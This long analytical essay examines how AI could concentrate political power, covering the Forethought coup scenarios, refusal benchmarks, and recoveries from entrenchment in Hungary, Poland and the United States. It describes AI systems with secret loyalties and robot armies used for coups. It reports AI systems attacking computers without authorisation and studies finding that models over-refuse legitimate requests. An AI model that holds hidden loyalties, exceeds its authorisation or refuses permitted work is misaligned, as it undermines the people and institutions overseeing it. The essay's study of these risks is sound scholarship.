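Finally, AI could apply a president's preferences to every decision in the executive branch. *Slaughter* gave presidents more legal power over their subordinates, but no president can read what almost three million employees write. Rozenshtein quotes Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, a general, would give orders as president and find that nothing happened. Even a diligent president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues. An AI system trained on the president's speeches, orders and posts could estimate what he would want on wetlands permits or organic labels, then check every memo against its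 estimates. Staff could keep the estimates accurate by asking the president about a sample of decisions.

According to Rozenshtein, a small part of this has already happened. In January 2025 the Trump administration emailed federal employees an offer that included deferred resignation. The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify the replies. It later asked employees to list their accomplishments for the week and used AI to assess whether their work was essential. Meta could not have withheld Llama the way Anthropic withheld its consent from the Pentagon, because anyone can download and run the model.

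Rozenshtein doesn't claim that the administration checked every employee for loyalty, which would go far beyond sorting replies to an email. Ordinary administrative law would also limit the use of a system that guesses the president's views. Courts require agencies to justify many decisions with evidence, and a prediction that the president would approve a decision about wetlands doesn't provide that evidence.

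### Loyal systems, secret loyalties and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They accept that this is far beyond the AI of 2025. AI this capable would create three risks.

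The first risk is that AI systems could be openly loyal to whoever holds an office. A government might train military robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying what to do when the two conflict. This could happen without any plot, because leaders have legitimate authority, laws are often ambiguous, and few people want weapons that dispute orders during a war.

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution but actually serves a particular person. The report considers leaders of AI companies the most likely source, though an official, an employee or a foreign state could also be responsible. In 2025, it judged that giving a prominent system such a loyalty without being noticed would be very difficult, but expected this to become easier once AI systems did most of the work of developing their successors. Detection methods should also improve, but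 outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are examining, or too little access.

The remaining risk is that a few people could have exclusive access to decisive capabilities. Training costs might drive most developers out of the market, or a government might merge them into one project. Within a project, leaders could reserve the strongest systems for themselves on security grounds. Officials and developers already restrict some models with strong hacking abilities to selected partners, often for good reasons, but this is very different from one person directing the only superhuman AI.

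Tom Davidson thinks that control of 10% of an automated military force might be enough for a coup if the other 90% had instructions to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he based this on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups as problems of coordination. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most of them join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters seize radio stations and announce victory to create that expectation.

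AI could also help plotters keep power after a coup. Davidson mentioned a coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually gave power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with their rule. If machines could do the work of people who stopped cooperating, future plotters would have less need to compromise.

### From a company to the army

In the route that starts with a developer, a company's AI becomes good enough to replace most of its researchers. Managers have rejected some engineers' requests for ethical limits and trained the AI to follow any lawful instruction. The chief executive then uses it to make later systems secretly loyal, with few employees left to notice. Because these systems are the best available, the armed forces buy them and use them to design weapons. When the government later tries to restrain the company, some of the government's own weapons obey the chief executive.

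Private companies have rarely overthrown governments, and then mostly in poor countries. American arms makers build fighter jets but don't employ the pilots, and the government buys from several companies. An AI developer could overthrow such a government only if its AI operated the weapons in place of people and the government had no other supplier.

Davidson also described a technical obstacle. A modern military would use hundreds of specialised systems, rather than one general-purpose model controlling every drone directly. A secret loyalty would have to survive in enough of those systems while contractors and counterintelligence officers looked for sabotage, which Davidson said might be impossible. The chief executive would also have to trust that the AI was loyal to him and not pursuing some goal of its own.

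### From the presidency to the army

A head of government would need less secrecy to seize power. In one scenario, a president argues during a confrontation with China that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, just as drones do now. Opponents warn that he could use them for a coup, but he has punished critics before, and enough legislators and officials give way. He then starts to ignore court orders. When people protest, he sends in the robots, which lack soldiers' reluctance to act against fellow citizens. He replaces officials who object with software.

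The presidential route, which relies on a robot army, doesn't involve a superhuman strategist. Davidson thinks such an army would clearly violate the Constitution's purpose, but he isn't confident that the text forbids one. Heads of government have also dismantled democracies without AI, as in Venezuela. This makes the presidential route more plausible than the corporate one, but it would take place largely in public. Congress could refuse to fund the army, officers could object to the command structure, and, if deployment took several years, voters would have at least one election before the robots were ready.

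When AXRP's host asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said 10%, but called the number "very made up" and gave no date. He roughly explained it as two uncertain steps at 40% each, which multiply to 16%, then wondered whether he should add the company and government routes together. If the two routes were independent and each had a 16% chance, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.84², or about 29%. A small change in the calculation can therefore nearly triple his estimate. The estimate shows that someone who has studied the subject takes it seriously, but it is too rough to establish whether the real probability is 1% or 30%.

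### Reasons for doubt

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that governments adopt software slowly and clumsily, and that AI had not yet transformed the executive branch when they wrote. Rozenshtein reported a ninefold increase in federal uses of generative AI in one year and $800 million in Pentagon AI contracts in July 2025, but a count of uses is weak evidence of how many officials a system can replace. Slow adoption gives legislators time to write rules. It offers less protection if a president automates a few sensitive offices first, because a government that wanted to punish its critics wouldn't need AI in every agency.

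Competition between developers is a better safeguard against a company than against a president. If several developers have similar systems, each can help governments and auditors examine the others, and none has a decisive lead. Forethought agrees that a single dominant project would be much more dangerous. But competition can also help a president find the most obedient supplier. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI and xAI accepted use of their systems for all lawful purposes.

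AI may also be less obedient than this argument requires. In the incidents of 2026, AI systems attacked computers without authorisation, which their makers didn't want. A careful president would hesitate to give such systems control of an army, but an overconfident one might do it anyway. Davidson points out that the coup could still succeed before the AI turned against the person who led it.

Human resistance to orders protects bad practices as well as good ones. In 1948, Truman ordered the armed forces to end racial segregation. Army leaders resisted, and the last segregated units lasted until 1954. A president with obedient AI could have carried out that order much faster. Human officials have also carried out many terrible orders without objection.

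Rozenshtein replies that professional independence, dissent and delay may be what protects the public from tyranny. This is more convincing when an official protects voters by refusing to falsify an election result than when one overrules them by quietly burying a lawful policy. Software could in principle refuse to falsify the result and still carry out the policy, which is the idea behind law-following AI. However, it would remove an official's freedom to delay a lawful but cruel order, which many people would miss.

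AI could strengthen the other branches too. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that it could help Congress draft laws faster, give judges expertise to match the executive's and help citizens defend their rights. But the executive would still have more data, more staff to direct the systems and more occasions to use them. Even an excellent AI model wouldn't let a House committee read a document that the White House refuses to hand over.

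### Losing power without a coup

Hadshar's later work puts more weight on gradual change. *Extreme power concentration*, which she wrote for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes three forces that could reinforce one another. People might use AI to seize control of institutions. AI might make a few people so rich that they could influence or bypass governments. And most people might lose the ability to understand what was happening and organise against it.

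The economic part of these checks depends on labour, because workers can strike and governments need their taxes. If AI did nearly all valuable work, AI companies might supply most government revenue, and politicians would have less reason to care about anyone else. This already happens in some oil-rich states, where rulers who live on oil money depend less on taxpayers, a pattern known as the resource curse. Leaders would also need fewer people to run large projects. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, many of whom could have quit.

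Hadshar imagines a scenario in which a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. Fearing China, the US government puts American AI development under a council of officials and company executives, and Apex gets three of the council's nine seats. By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes. The president wants to block an Apex merger, but the council's economic models, which run on Apex systems, predict collapse if he does, and he drops the idea. By 2035 Apex and the company it merged with control most of what the other council members see, and they could seize power openly but don't need to.

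Elections would continue in such a world. In an interview recorded in December 2025, Hadshar told Qureshi that parties might use biased AI to choose candidates who suited the technology companies. The candidates would compete to offer voters the largest handouts, while a small group decided foreign policy and investment. People might accept this because they were getting richer.

Extreme concentration of power would be hard to achieve because almost nobody wants it, including many people who are powerful today. Hadshar answers that resistance could still fail because events could move too fast for institutions that evolved at human speed, wars and unemployment would compete for attention, and rich people who might resist could see their investments rise sharply. It would also be hard to tell ordinary lobbying from the first steps toward permanent control. These reasons don't show that resistance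 would fail. The public was at least paying attention by the November 2026 midterms, when AI weighed heavily on many voters' choices and the winning party promised to investigate the AI companies.

Her account also depends on AI replacing most human work. She told Qureshi that if AI never advanced beyond the systems of that time, she would expect only a moderate concentration of power, of the kind seen before in history. Her 80,000 Hours article cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance that it could do all occupations by 2116. The two questions sound similar, so the 69-year gap suggests that the researchers had no stable view. The article also lists forces that could spread power out, such as cheap access to strong models and rivals that catch up quickly.

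Researchers who share Hadshar's worry about extreme power concentration disagree about how it is most likely to happen. In *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, she warns readers not to treat her article as a consensus. Some of her colleagues worry mainly about company leaders, others worry mainly about heads of state, and some think unintended changes are the greater danger.

### Do today's models refuse?

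If AI systems replace officials, refusals by those systems might make up for some of the resistance that officials used to provide. Researchers have begun to test this, mostly by sending chat requests to public models.

*The Dictatorship Eval* (Hall, March 2026) tested five models on 138 scenarios inspired by historical authoritarian methods, such as surveillance of dissidents and attacks on judicial independence. Other AI models scored each answer from 1 to 5, and Hall counted 4 or more as resistance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, Grok 4 complied with about half, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80%. Euphemistic wording made the models comply somewhat more often. But when Hall asked for routine changes to software that plainly served an authoritarian project, all five complied almost every time.

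That last result matters most for government work. Large organisations often divide questionable projects into innocent-looking tasks, so a clerk who processes one form may not know what it is for. But clerks talk to one another, and some eventually work out what they are part of. A model that sees only its own task has less chance to do so, and in Hall's test the models rarely objected even when the software's purpose was clearly visible. Hall had not yet checked the AI judges' scores against human ratings, and developers have released newer models since.

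*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) was a larger and more controlled experiment with 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. It used 576 requests for help in changing who has power, and 192 control requests that shifted nobody's power but might be refused for other reasons. Each model answered each request once, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. An AI judge counted answers as refusals only if they gave no significant help.

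| Type of request | Who gains or loses power | Average share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | The user gains and nobody loses | 3.1% |
| Disempowerment | Someone else loses and the user gains nothing | 14.5% |
| Power grab | The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Control | Nobody | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused power grabs most often and self-empowerment least often among the three types of power-related requests. The average model refused 13.8% of attempts to take power from an individual and 41.3% of attempts to take it from a society, so it gave at least some help with more than half of the largest power grabs. Some models almost never refused requests about power, while the strictest refused about 35%.

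These figures don't measure willingness to help with coups. Someone who wants a colleague's job is also trying to take power. The requests didn't specify any means, lawful or unlawful, and some were for fiction. A higher refusal rate isn't always better, and the models might have answered differently with their reasoning switched on. The pattern is still mildly encouraging, because it suggests models respond to the number of people who stand to lose power.

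Hall also gives the case against more refusals. The same request to "streamline content moderation workflows" could come from an honest official or a censor, and a model often can't distinguish the two. If private companies train models to refuse whatever looks suspicious, they gain a veto over elected governments, which was the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. As a compromise, Hall proposes that models should get better at recognising what they are helping to build, while public institutions decide when models should refuse.

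Refusals by AI models can hurt the people checks are meant to protect. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models to help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of 14,650 requests. In most cases they discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience, but they often still refused to help. Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes a follow-up in which users wanted to evade authoritarian measures like those in Hall's scenarios. The models again deferred too readily to authority, whatever its source.

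Governments' restrictions can show up in models too. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten models responded to political requests that were identical except for the country. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the country was China. They also refused to help with organising people more often than with expressing opinions, even when the organisers supported the government. Research has found that Chinese censorship also targets collective action more than criticism, but the experiment can't show that Chinese regulation caused the refusals.

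The problem isn't limited to Chinese models. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models and found them more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise repressive leaders and governments as they were to refuse to criticise others. Citizens under repressive governments, who most need help criticising them, may therefore get the least help from AI assistants.

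All of this evidence comes from people using models in ordinary ways. Hall acknowledges that his test can't show what someone with special access inside a government or developer could get a model to do. A developer's leaders can retrain its models, and Forethought notes that some employees already have access to versions with few guardrails. A government can negotiate looser terms or run an open model on its own computers.

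## What makes a lost check easier or harder to restore?

Voting out the leaders who weakened a check does not by itself restore it. The new government still has to change the rules, replace the people and find out what happened, and the old government may have deliberately made all of this harder.

### Formal and functional entrenchment

*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) divides entrenchment into two kinds. Formal entrenchment changes the rules for holding elections or for passing and repealing laws. For example, a party might redraw voting districts so that it rarely loses, or require a two-thirds vote to repeal its tax law. Functional entrenchment leaves those rules alone and changes who votes, who judges or who benefits. Sachs's summary on the labour-law blog OnLabor gives the example of white conservatives in the American South in the 1940s, who used restrictive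 labour laws to stay in office. Those laws made it harder for unions to organise and get their members to the polls.

Judges and legal scholars worry a lot about formal entrenchment and mostly excuse functional entrenchment. Levinson and Sachs ask why, since both can keep the same people in power. One reason is that almost every successful policy strengthens its own supporters. A state pension, for example, creates pensioners who vote to keep it, and few people would call that an attack on democracy.

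A new majority with enough votes can repeal a formal rule quickly. Functional changes take longer to undo because there may be no single clause to repeal. For example, if legislators lift restrictions on unions, the members who left over the previous twenty years don't immediately return.

In *Entrenchment* (2019), the sociologist Paul Starr explains how such arrangements last. Some last because powerful people designed them to last. Others last because people adapt to them, by investing money or planning careers around them, until a reversal would hurt many who had no part in the original decision. American slavery had both kinds of support. The Constitution gave slaveholding states extra seats in the House by counting three-fifths of the people they enslaved, and those people came to make up much of the South's wealth. It took a civil war to end slavery. Starr also applies the concept of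 entrenchment to arrangements that many people value, such as constitutional rights and welfare programmes.

The same process can protect checks. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, argues that powerful people obey constitutions partly because many groups come to rely on existing institutions and would lose if they fell. A government office that has tested AI models for only three years has few groups that rely on it enough to defend it.

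### Hungary after April 2026

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010 and adopted a new constitution the next year without opposition support. It put rules on many subjects, including courts, elections and parts of family policy, into "cardinal laws" that later parliaments could change only with a two-thirds vote. Fidesz also gave loyal officials long terms, such as nine years for the chief prosecutor and twelve for constitutional judges. A Budget Council could refuse its consent to a budget, and the president could dissolve a parliament that had not passed one by 31 March. So if an opposition party had won narrowly, Orbán's appointees could have brought it down within a year.

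Forming a government in Hungary takes 100 of parliament's 199 seats, but amending the constitution takes 133. On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won 141 seats, according to ntv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026). With nine fewer seats, Magyar would still have been prime minister, but he would have needed votes from other parties to remove most of these obstacles. Orbán's electoral law, which awards extra seats to winners, helped Tisza.

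The government took office in May. AP's *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026) reports that by mid-July it had removed many political appointees, suspended the news service of public television and radio, and closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán's opponents saw as a tool for intimidating critics. Parliament also limited prime ministers to eight years in office, which bars Orbán from returning to the post.

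On 13 July parliament passed a much larger amendment by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz stayed away. The amendment ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz legislators had elected in 2024 and who could have delayed new laws by sending them to the Constitutional Court. It made constitutional judges retire at 70 and barred people who had served 12 years in parliament from standing again. According to Cicero's *Péter Magyar festigt seine Macht* (2026), it also reduced the number of cardinal laws, abolished the Budget Council's veto and let Tisza replace five of the court's 15 judges. Sulyok signed the amendment five days later because he saw no legal way to refuse, though Reuters' *Hungary’s Orban-allied president signs law change ending his term in office* quotes him as calling it "a negative precedent".

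Human Rights Watch had also criticised Orbán, but its *Hungary* (2026) warned that the removals lacked due process. The public had five days to comment, and the government bypassed the existing impeachment procedure. Human Rights Watch also compared the judges' age limit with one Fidesz used in 2011 to force out senior judges, which the EU's highest court later found unlawful.

The government had a practical reason to avoid impeachment, because the Constitutional Court would have conducted it and the court's president, Péter Polt, was an Orbán ally. That excuses the removal of Sulyok better than it excuses the 12-year limit, which affects almost nobody in Tisza, a party new to parliament, but stops the leader of the Fidesz group from standing at the next election. Balázs Hidvéghi of Fidesz called the changes political revenge in Infostart's *Hidvéghi Balázs* (2026), and said in October that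 his party was waiting for an opinion from the Venice Commission, a European panel of constitutional experts. Cutting the number of cardinal laws, however, leaves later majorities freer to undo what Tisza does.

Hungary still lacks a new constitution, a new electoral law and new rules on party funding. Fakti's *Péter Magyar launches process for a new constitution of Hungary* (2026) reports that citizens can comment on the drafting process until 15 January 2027 and that Magyar expects it to last at least a year. A 40-member council will advise, with ten members from the governing party and six from opposition groups in parliament, but the government will write the text. Tisza already has enough votes to pass a constitution, but consulting people who didn't vote for it takes time. A constitution written only by the winners can be replaced once they lose power, as Orbán's is now being. Magyar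 also wants to stop any future two-thirds majority from amending the text, which would protect any mistakes in it as well as his repairs.

### Poland after December 2023

Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) governed for eight years, half as long as Orbán, and never had the votes to change the constitution, yet the damage has been harder to repair. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) describes how PiS refused to recognise judges whom the outgoing parliament had chosen for the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that can strike down laws, and installed its own. In 2017 it also took control of the council that nominates ordinary judges. The council went on to nominate more than two thousand judges, and European courts have questioned whether judges nominated this way lawfully hold their posts.

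Donald Tusk became prime minister on 13 December 2023 with a coalition of 248 members in a lower house of 460. Overriding a presidential veto takes 276 votes if all 460 members vote. The president, Andrzej Duda, was a PiS ally.

Tusk's ministers moved quickly where they could act alone. Within a week the culture minister had dismissed the heads of public television and radio, using the state's rights as owner of the companies. When Duda vetoed their funding, the minister put the companies into liquidation, which kept them on air under his control. A new national prosecutor took over in January 2024. In February the European Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion that the Commission had withheld over the rule of law. Some of the ministers' methods were legally doubtful. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Warsaw group that had often criticised PiS, said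 this of the methods used on the broadcasters.

The government needed legislation to change the courts, but its bills stalled. Parliament passed two bills to overhaul the Tribunal, and Duda sent them to the Tribunal for review, which left its judges to rule on a plan to replace them. Tribunal judges serve nine-year terms, and the last of those PiS chose can stay until 2031. Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS also backed, won the presidency in June 2025 for a term that runs until 2030, well past the next parliamentary election.

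Even a friendly president couldn't quickly solve the problem of the disputed judges, because people have divorced, inherited houses and gone to prison on their rulings. A law voiding all of those appointments would have to specify what happens to the rulings. This is an especially awkward case of Starr's point about adaptation.

Poland's presidential veto might have restrained PiS if the president had belonged to another party, but after 2023 it protected what PiS had done. Hungary had concentrated nearly all power over the constitution in a two-thirds majority, so whoever won that majority could undo nearly everything. This doesn't justify the Hungarian design, because Hungarians waited 16 years for another party to win that majority and might have waited much longer.

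### The Church Committee

American reformers had an easier task in the 1970s. In December 1974 The New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on Americans inside the United States. The Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up an investigative committee, which Senator Frank Church chaired. The committee found that the CIA had opened Americans' mail, that the National Security Agency had obtained copies of international telegrams for almost thirty years, and that the FBI had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as urging him to kill himself.

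By 1977, both chambers of Congress had created permanent intelligence committees. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required a warrant from a special court for most wiretapping of suspected foreign agents inside the United States. The Senate approved it by 95 to 1, and Jimmy Carter signed it less than four years after the first revelations.

Ordinary laws were enough for this because the intelligence agencies had secretly worked around the law without rewriting it, so no hostile court or two-thirds rule stood in the way. The abuses had happened under presidents of both parties, so neither party had to defend them. The agencies would lose some freedom but keep their jobs and most of their budgets.

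The committee also had the agencies' files, but some investigators have had to work without such records. In 1973 the CIA's director, Richard Helms, ordered the destruction of the records of MKULTRA, a programme that included drug experiments on people who hadn't consented. About 20,000 pages survived because someone had stored them with financial papers, and the agency found them only in 1977.

The reforms were also easy to evade. After the attacks of September 2001, George W. Bush authorised wiretapping without the court's warrants, and the public didn't learn of it for four years. The phone-records programme that Snowden revealed was easier to end. The statute behind it was due to expire on 1 June 2015, so its defenders needed votes to keep the programme. They couldn't get enough, and Congress replaced it with a narrower one.

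### How often do countries recover?

The best statistics come from V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg. It combines experts' ratings and other data into an Electoral Democracy Index that runs from 0 to 1. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) uses the index to study declines between 1900 and 2022, in autocracies as well as democracies. A decline counts if the score falls by at least 0.10 in total. It becomes a "democratic turnaround" if a rise of similar size starts within five years of the decline's end.

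They found 98 turnarounds in 65 countries, or 48% of the 204 declines that had finished. Since the mid-1990s, the share has been about 70% (32 of 46). In 93% of turnarounds, the country ended up close to its old score or above it. These figures leave out 40 declines that were still under way in 2022. If none of those turned around, the share for the whole period would fall from 48% to 40%.

Bianchi and colleagues used the same data and reached a much gloomier conclusion. They looked only at countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back, and called a recovery enduring if the score fell by no more than 0.05 over the next five years. Before 1994, 81.8% of recoveries were enduring. Since then, only those in Mali and Malawi have been, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

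The article gives the recent success rate as 10.5% (2 of 19), although it counts 21 recoveries. Five of the 21 ended in 2022, too late to assess. Excluding them raises the rate only slightly, to 12.5% (2 of 16).

The two results don't contradict each other, because Nord and colleagues ask how many declines end in a recovery and Bianchi and colleagues ask how many recoveries last. Bianchi and colleagues also leave out turnarounds that began and ended in countries that weren't democracies, which make up 36 of the 68 that brought countries back to roughly their old score. A country fails their test if its score slips by 0.06 after recovering, a drop too small for Nord and colleagues to count as a new decline.

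Both counts can miss cases like Poland. Kaufman (2025) points out that studies of outright breakdown leave out a much larger number of declines that stop short of it. A January 2025 V-Dem policy brief lists Poland among the democracies that avoided breakdown, so Poland falls outside the sample of Bianchi and colleagues, even though they discuss it at length.

The brief also covers declines that start in a democracy, which are the most relevant to the United States. Of the 49 such cases since 1994 with a known outcome, democracy broke down in 41, and a little over half of those breakdowns led to a recovery. The countries that recovered turned around early, on average within six years of the first decline. Recovery almost never happened after ten years, with Bolivia as a possible exception. This may partly reflect how bad the damage was, since a shallow decline is easier to stop quickly. Hungary's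 decline lasted well over ten years, so if its scores return to their old level and stay there, the ten-year pattern will look much weaker.

Bianchi and colleagues blame the short life of recoveries on three things: officials left over from the old government, new leaders who like the powers they inherit, and weaker international support for democracy. Sri Lanka had the first two. Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 by promising to limit its powers, but found his predecessor's loyalists throughout the state. Three years later he dismissed his prime minister and gave the job to his predecessor. The power grab failed, but the predecessor's brother won the next presidential election. Zambia's president, Hakainde Hichilema, whose predecessor had jailed him, came to power in 2021 and has since become less tolerant of critics. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) cites Zambia as a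 sign that recoveries can be fragile.

### When a reform helps the next abuser

Reformers may also build something useful to a later government with worse intentions. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models this problem for governments that use AI to make administrative decisions. The model has three stages:

1. Lawmakers set safeguards. These limit how many versions of a plan politicians can put through review, separate the reviewers from the people who carry out decisions, and let victims get bad decisions reversed quickly.
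2. Legislators and agencies, under pressure to save money, choose how much official work to route through AI and how far to standardise the review of its output. More AI requires more standardisation, because staff can't examine every doubtful case by hand.
3. A new executive takes over. A democratic one serves the public within the rules. An autocratic one can break the rules openly, or look for abuses that pass review.

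A tax agency might use AI to decide which charities to investigate, with a fixed checklist for approving each case. The checklist would make it easy for a court to spot a case that broke the rules. But a president who wants to harass charities for their criticism could have staff redraft the accusations until they pass the checklist, then use the same wording against hundreds more charities.

Let F₀ be the chance that open abuse succeeds and p the chance that abuse within the rules succeeds. Checks on the autocrat hold only if both kinds of abuse fail, so the total risk is F = 1 − (1 − F₀)(1 − p). Standardisation lowers F₀ and raises p. Suppose a first round of reform cuts F₀ from 50% to 20% and raises p from 10% to 15%. The total risk falls from 55% to 32%. There is little open abuse left for a second round to prevent, so F₀ drops only to 18%, while p rises to 25%. The total risk rises to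 38.5%.

In Peterson's main version, p = 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + ηxs)). Here x is the scale of AI use, s is the degree of standardisation, μ₀ is the opportunity for abuse that exists anyway, and η measures how much a standardised system helps an insider, which good safeguards reduce. More standardisation increases the total risk when

(1 − F₀)ηx > −∂F₀/∂s

Further standardisation becomes dangerous when it would help an autocrat who works within the rules more than it would prevent open abuse. This help counts only in cases where open abuse would have failed. It grows as a government uses AI more widely, so the danger comes sooner.

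In Peterson's model, giving outside overseers better records always reduces the risk, while making the line between approval and rejection more predictable always increases it. Reforms usually combine the two changes. A later democratic government may want to keep the better records and undo the other change, but rebuilding a system that already handles thousands of cases is expensive, so the government may stop halfway and leave the system still easy to abuse.

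The model contains no data, so it can't be used to judge whether any real agency has reached this point. It also assumes that clearer rules still leave plenty of ambiguous cases to exploit. Peterson acknowledges that if standardisation removes ambiguity fast enough, the danger may never appear. The argument is still a useful warning for reformers who assume that any rule binding them will also bind their successors.

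### What helps and what hinders

People who expect to lose everything when they leave office have a strong reason not to leave. Balaton Zeitung's *Gajdos* reports that a Hungarian minister said Polt would soon have to answer to a new authority that would recover stolen assets. Hungarians may well be owed this accountability, but leaders elsewhere will notice it too. In Chile, by contrast, Augusto Pinochet gave up the presidency in 1990, after losing a referendum, with an amnesty in place and command of the army until 1998. His departure was peaceful, but Chile did not abolish its unelected senators or let presidents dismiss military commanders freely until 2005.

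Dependence on a supplier is a newer obstacle to restoring a check. Even the Pentagon, which had strong reason to hurry, got six months to phase out Claude. A new government that inherited an agency run on one company's AI might need that company's help just to learn how the agency had made past decisions.

| Factor | Easier to reverse | Harder to reverse | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default expiry | The power ends unless legislators renew it | The power continues until they repeal it | Congress let the phone-records statute lapse in 2015, but needs two-thirds to end an emergency the president wants to keep |
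| Number of vetoes | One election can supply every vote needed | Allies of the old government can still block new laws | Hungary changed its constitution within three months; Polish presidents have held up court reform |
| Length of appointments | Terms end soon after power changes hands | Loyalists stay for many years | Some of the judges PiS chose can serve until 2031 |
| Surviving records | Investigators can get the files | Officials have destroyed or hidden them | The Church Committee read agency files; Helms had most of the MKULTRA records destroyed |
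| Dependence on one supplier | The agency can switch and keep its data | Only the supplier can run or explain the system | The Pentagon's six-month phase-out of Claude |
| What incumbents stand to lose | They can retire safely or run again | They face prison, ruin or a ban from politics | Pinochet's amnesty eased his exit; Hungary's new authority raises the stakes for Orbán's allies |

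## Could advanced AI make the loss permanent?

Hungary and Poland could start to restore their checks because voters were able to remove the people who had weakened them. If AI freed a ruler from depending on voters, soldiers and officials, lost checks might never return.

### How entrenched regimes have ended

Many regimes have fallen even though nobody could vote them out, usually for one or more of these reasons:

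- Death and succession: Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years until he died in November 1975. The country held free elections in June 1977.
- Splits among supporters: in April 1974 Portuguese army officers, tired of colonial wars in Africa, ended a dictatorship of nearly half a century in a single day.
- Revolt: Romanian crowds turned on Nicolae Ceaușescu in December 1989, and he fell once the army changed sides.
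- Economic failure: Suharto had run Indonesia for more than thirty years when the Asian financial crisis wrecked its economy. He resigned in May 1998.
- Foreign defeat: Argentina's generals lost the Falklands war to Britain in 1982 and held elections the next year.

Some of these causes are more common than others. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by regime insiders removed 205 of them, popular uprisings removed 32, and foreign intervention removed 16. Spain was unusual because most dictatorships survive the dictator's death.

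Dictators therefore have most to fear from the people they work with. But Svolik counted leaders, not regimes, and one general often replaces another without anyone's rights improving.

### *AGI and Lock-in*

The most detailed argument that AI could end this pattern is *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, hosted by Forethought. The paper claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, would make it possible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The argument has three steps.

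The first is to store the goal without drift. Human successors reinterpret what they inherit, as Deng Xiaoping did when he kept Mao's portrait over Tiananmen Square but reversed Mao's economic policy. Computers can copy information exactly and repair it. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a file, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a particular bit wrong between checks. If the errors are independent, a majority vote gets that bit wrong about three times in a trillion, and regular repairs stop errors from building up. The stored file could be an AI system that already has the goal, or even a software emulation of a person's brain, which others could consult when the goal was ambiguous.

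The institution must then carry out the goal reliably. An AI system that keeps learning might drift even if the original file stays the same, so the institution could compare it with saved versions, have several systems approve any change, and restart any system that drifts. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a simple version in which a regime saves a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

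Finally, AI takes over the work of the soldiers, officials and engineers whose support the regime used to need. The founder's death then matters less because the AI systems can keep pursuing the founder's goal. Copies of a loyal system don't split into factions over ambitions of their own, and robot soldiers don't side with protesters. An economic crisis could still make people miserable, but it would be less dangerous to a regime that didn't need their labour or taxes.

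Finnveden and his co-authors argue that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They assume that somebody builds AGI and can make it pursue a given goal faithfully. For the million-year claim, they also assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. The remaining threats are external ones, such as natural disasters and alien civilisations, and the eventual exhaustion of usable energy.

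A president who captured one country's army and courts would not meet the assumption about world powers, since rival states could still defeat or undermine the regime. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect a national AI-backed autocracy to last longer than earlier autocracies, but not to expect it to last a million years.

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but he listed lock-in among the weak points of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he called his main treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it rested on no in-depth technical report, only some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail, but it has no observations of a regime that works this way, because none has ever existed.

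### What a yearly chance of reversal implies

How long a regime lasts depends heavily on the threats that remain. For illustration, if a regime has the same chance r of being reversed every year, its chance of surviving t years is (1 − r)ᵗ. Half of such regimes are gone after ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − r) years.

| Yearly chance of reversal | Time until half are gone | Share left after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
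| 5% | 13.5 years | 0.6% |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% |

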